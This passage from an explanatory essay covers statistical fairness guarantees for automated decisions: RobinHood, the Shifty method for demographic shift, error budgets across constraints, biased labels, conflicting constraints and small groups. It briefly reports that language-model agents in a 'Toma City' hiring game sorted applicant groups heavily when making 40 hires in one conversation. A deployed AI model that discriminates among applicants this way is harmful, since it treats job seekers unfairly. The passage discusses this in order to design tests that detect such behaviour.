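Later in 2019, Metevier and colleagues extended the approach to bandit problems with an algorithm called RobinHood. According to UMass, they tested it with real data on predicting loan repayment, predicting future crime and improving an online tutorial. RobinHood learns from a log of past decisions, so it can test a new policy before anyone is subject to it. But because of selective feedback, the log contains results only for decisions that were made, so a firm that has never put a woman in trading cannot use its log to test a policy that would.

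According to *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025), RobinHood can also be hard to use with large datasets that have many features, and its guarantee can make it too cautious. The paper also gives an example of why some constraint is needed. In a system that reminds people to collect their prescriptions, optimising the overall result without considering groups widened the gap between two groups.

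### When the population changes

The test estimates unfairness in the population that supplied the data. If different people start to apply, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the model worked perfectly and the sample accurately reflected the original population.

Suppose the agent selects younger men and women at the same rate, but its selection rates for older men and women differ by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that the men and women who apply have the same mix of ages. If 20 per cent of applicants are older, the overall gap is 2 points, within a limit of 4. If that share rises to 50 per cent, the gap becomes 5 points and the agent breaks the limit.

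Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, restore the guarantee when the user can say in advance how the mix of people will change. They give each record in the test a weight:

weight for a type of person = share of that type after the change / share in the training data

When the constraint concerns only some people, such as suitable applicants, the shares are calculated among those people only. In the example, older applicants get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and younger ones get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted gap is 0.2 × 2.5 × 10 = 5 points, so the test can reject the agent before the new applicants arrive. The weights also make the estimate less precise, because it depends more on the few older people in the data.

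A firm rarely knows the future mix exactly, so it can give a range for each group's share, such as 20 to 50 per cent for older applicants. The algorithm, Shifty, then uses the mix within those ranges that produces the highest upper bound on unfairness.

The guarantee holds only if nothing changes within each type. Older applicants, for example, must have the same distribution of features, gender and performance as before, and only their number may change. If they start sending army records instead of ordinary CVs, the weights will not correct for that. The user also has to pick the right characteristic and a range that turns out to contain the real mix.

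The main experiments in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* used the American census records described earlier, with a fairness constraint on race and a simulated change in the population after training. When the change was known, Shifty's models broke the fairness limit in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, as intended. Ordinary Seldonian models were fair on the original population but often broke the limit after the change. Shifty matched their accuracy but needed slightly more data. It also kept to the limit when the researchers supplied only ranges for the new population's make-up and then chose the least favourable mix within them, but under some constraints it frequently found no solution.

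A method called RFLearn broke the limit on selection rates in every trial, both before and after the change, but on average it exceeded the limit by only 0.0175. Counting failures makes this result look worse than it is, because the count doesn't measure how serious each failure was.

The researchers created each change by resampling a fixed set of records, so their assumption was true by design. The experiments therefore show that the method works when the assumption holds, but not how often it holds in practice. The hospital studies described earlier suggest that real changes are often more complicated.

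### Testing agents that keep learning

A Seldonian test applies to a fixed policy, but later work goes somewhat further. Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* lists extensions to environments that change over time and to deliberately corrupted data, as well as machine-checked proofs of the guarantees.

In principle, a firm could use the same kind of test on a language-model agent, since it requires only the agent's decisions and a way to score them. However, a test of single decisions could have passed the models in the Toma City hiring game. They sorted the groups only slightly when each vacancy came in a fresh conversation, but heavily when they made 40 hires in one conversation.

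The test would have to treat a whole run of hires as one observation, so 30 runs of 40 hires would give 30 observations, not 1,200. If the standard deviation of stratification scores across runs were 0.3, the safety margin would be about 0.09. That is small enough to detect the stratification in Toma City, though a real firm would need months to complete each run of 40 hires.

### What the user has to get right

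Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not prevent behaviour "that the user never considered", so someone has to name each harm in advance. A firm can add more constraints, but each has its own chance of failure. If ten constraints each have a 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 50 per cent. The firm could keep that overall chance to at most 5 per cent by allowing each constraint only a 0.5 per cent chance of failing, but this widens every safety margin.

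Naming the right harm does not help if the records misstate it. If managers rate women 0.2 too low and a model predicts the managers' ratings perfectly, its average error is zero for men and women, so it passes the test used for the Brazilian grades. A limit on selection rates avoids this problem because it does not use ratings, but it can rule out an accurate agent. Gaucher and colleagues' correction is another option if the bias is the same for everyone in a group.

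Some constraints also contradict each other. Suppose women's real grades are on average 0.3 points higher than men's, and a university wants both the average predictions and the average errors to be within 0.1 of each other for women and men. The three gaps are linked:

gap in errors = gap in predictions − gap in real grades

If the gap in predictions is at most 0.1, women's average error is at least 0.2 below men's, so no model can satisfy both demands. A Seldonian algorithm will then usually return "no solution found". That is less misleading than returning a model that breaks one of the rules without warning, but the algorithm can also return this result when there is too little data, and the user has to work out which problem caused it.

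Developers cannot determine mathematically which demand to drop. A reviewer of *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier and colleagues, NeurIPS 2019) objected that the paper used the word "fair" too freely, when it offers a way to make models adhere to chosen statistical properties. The objection is sound and applies to all the methods in this section. Giguere and colleagues recommend that developers choose the measure with experts in the field and the people who have a stake in the decisions.

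Small groups are the hardest problem. With 20 women and 20 men in the test data and the same standard deviation of 0.5, the safety margin is 0.19, so even a model with no measured gap would fail a limit of 0.05. To pass, the test data would have to include about 270 pairs, which means 540 women in total if the firm sets aside half its records for testing.

Thomas and colleagues reply that a lack of data is no reason to use a method with no guarantee, and that users can choose a weaker guarantee if they must. But a result of "no solution found" still affects the applicants, because the firm has posts to fill and will probably go on using its recruiters or its old model, which nobody has tested. If the group is small because the firm has rarely hired from it, the firm has to explore before any model can pass the test.
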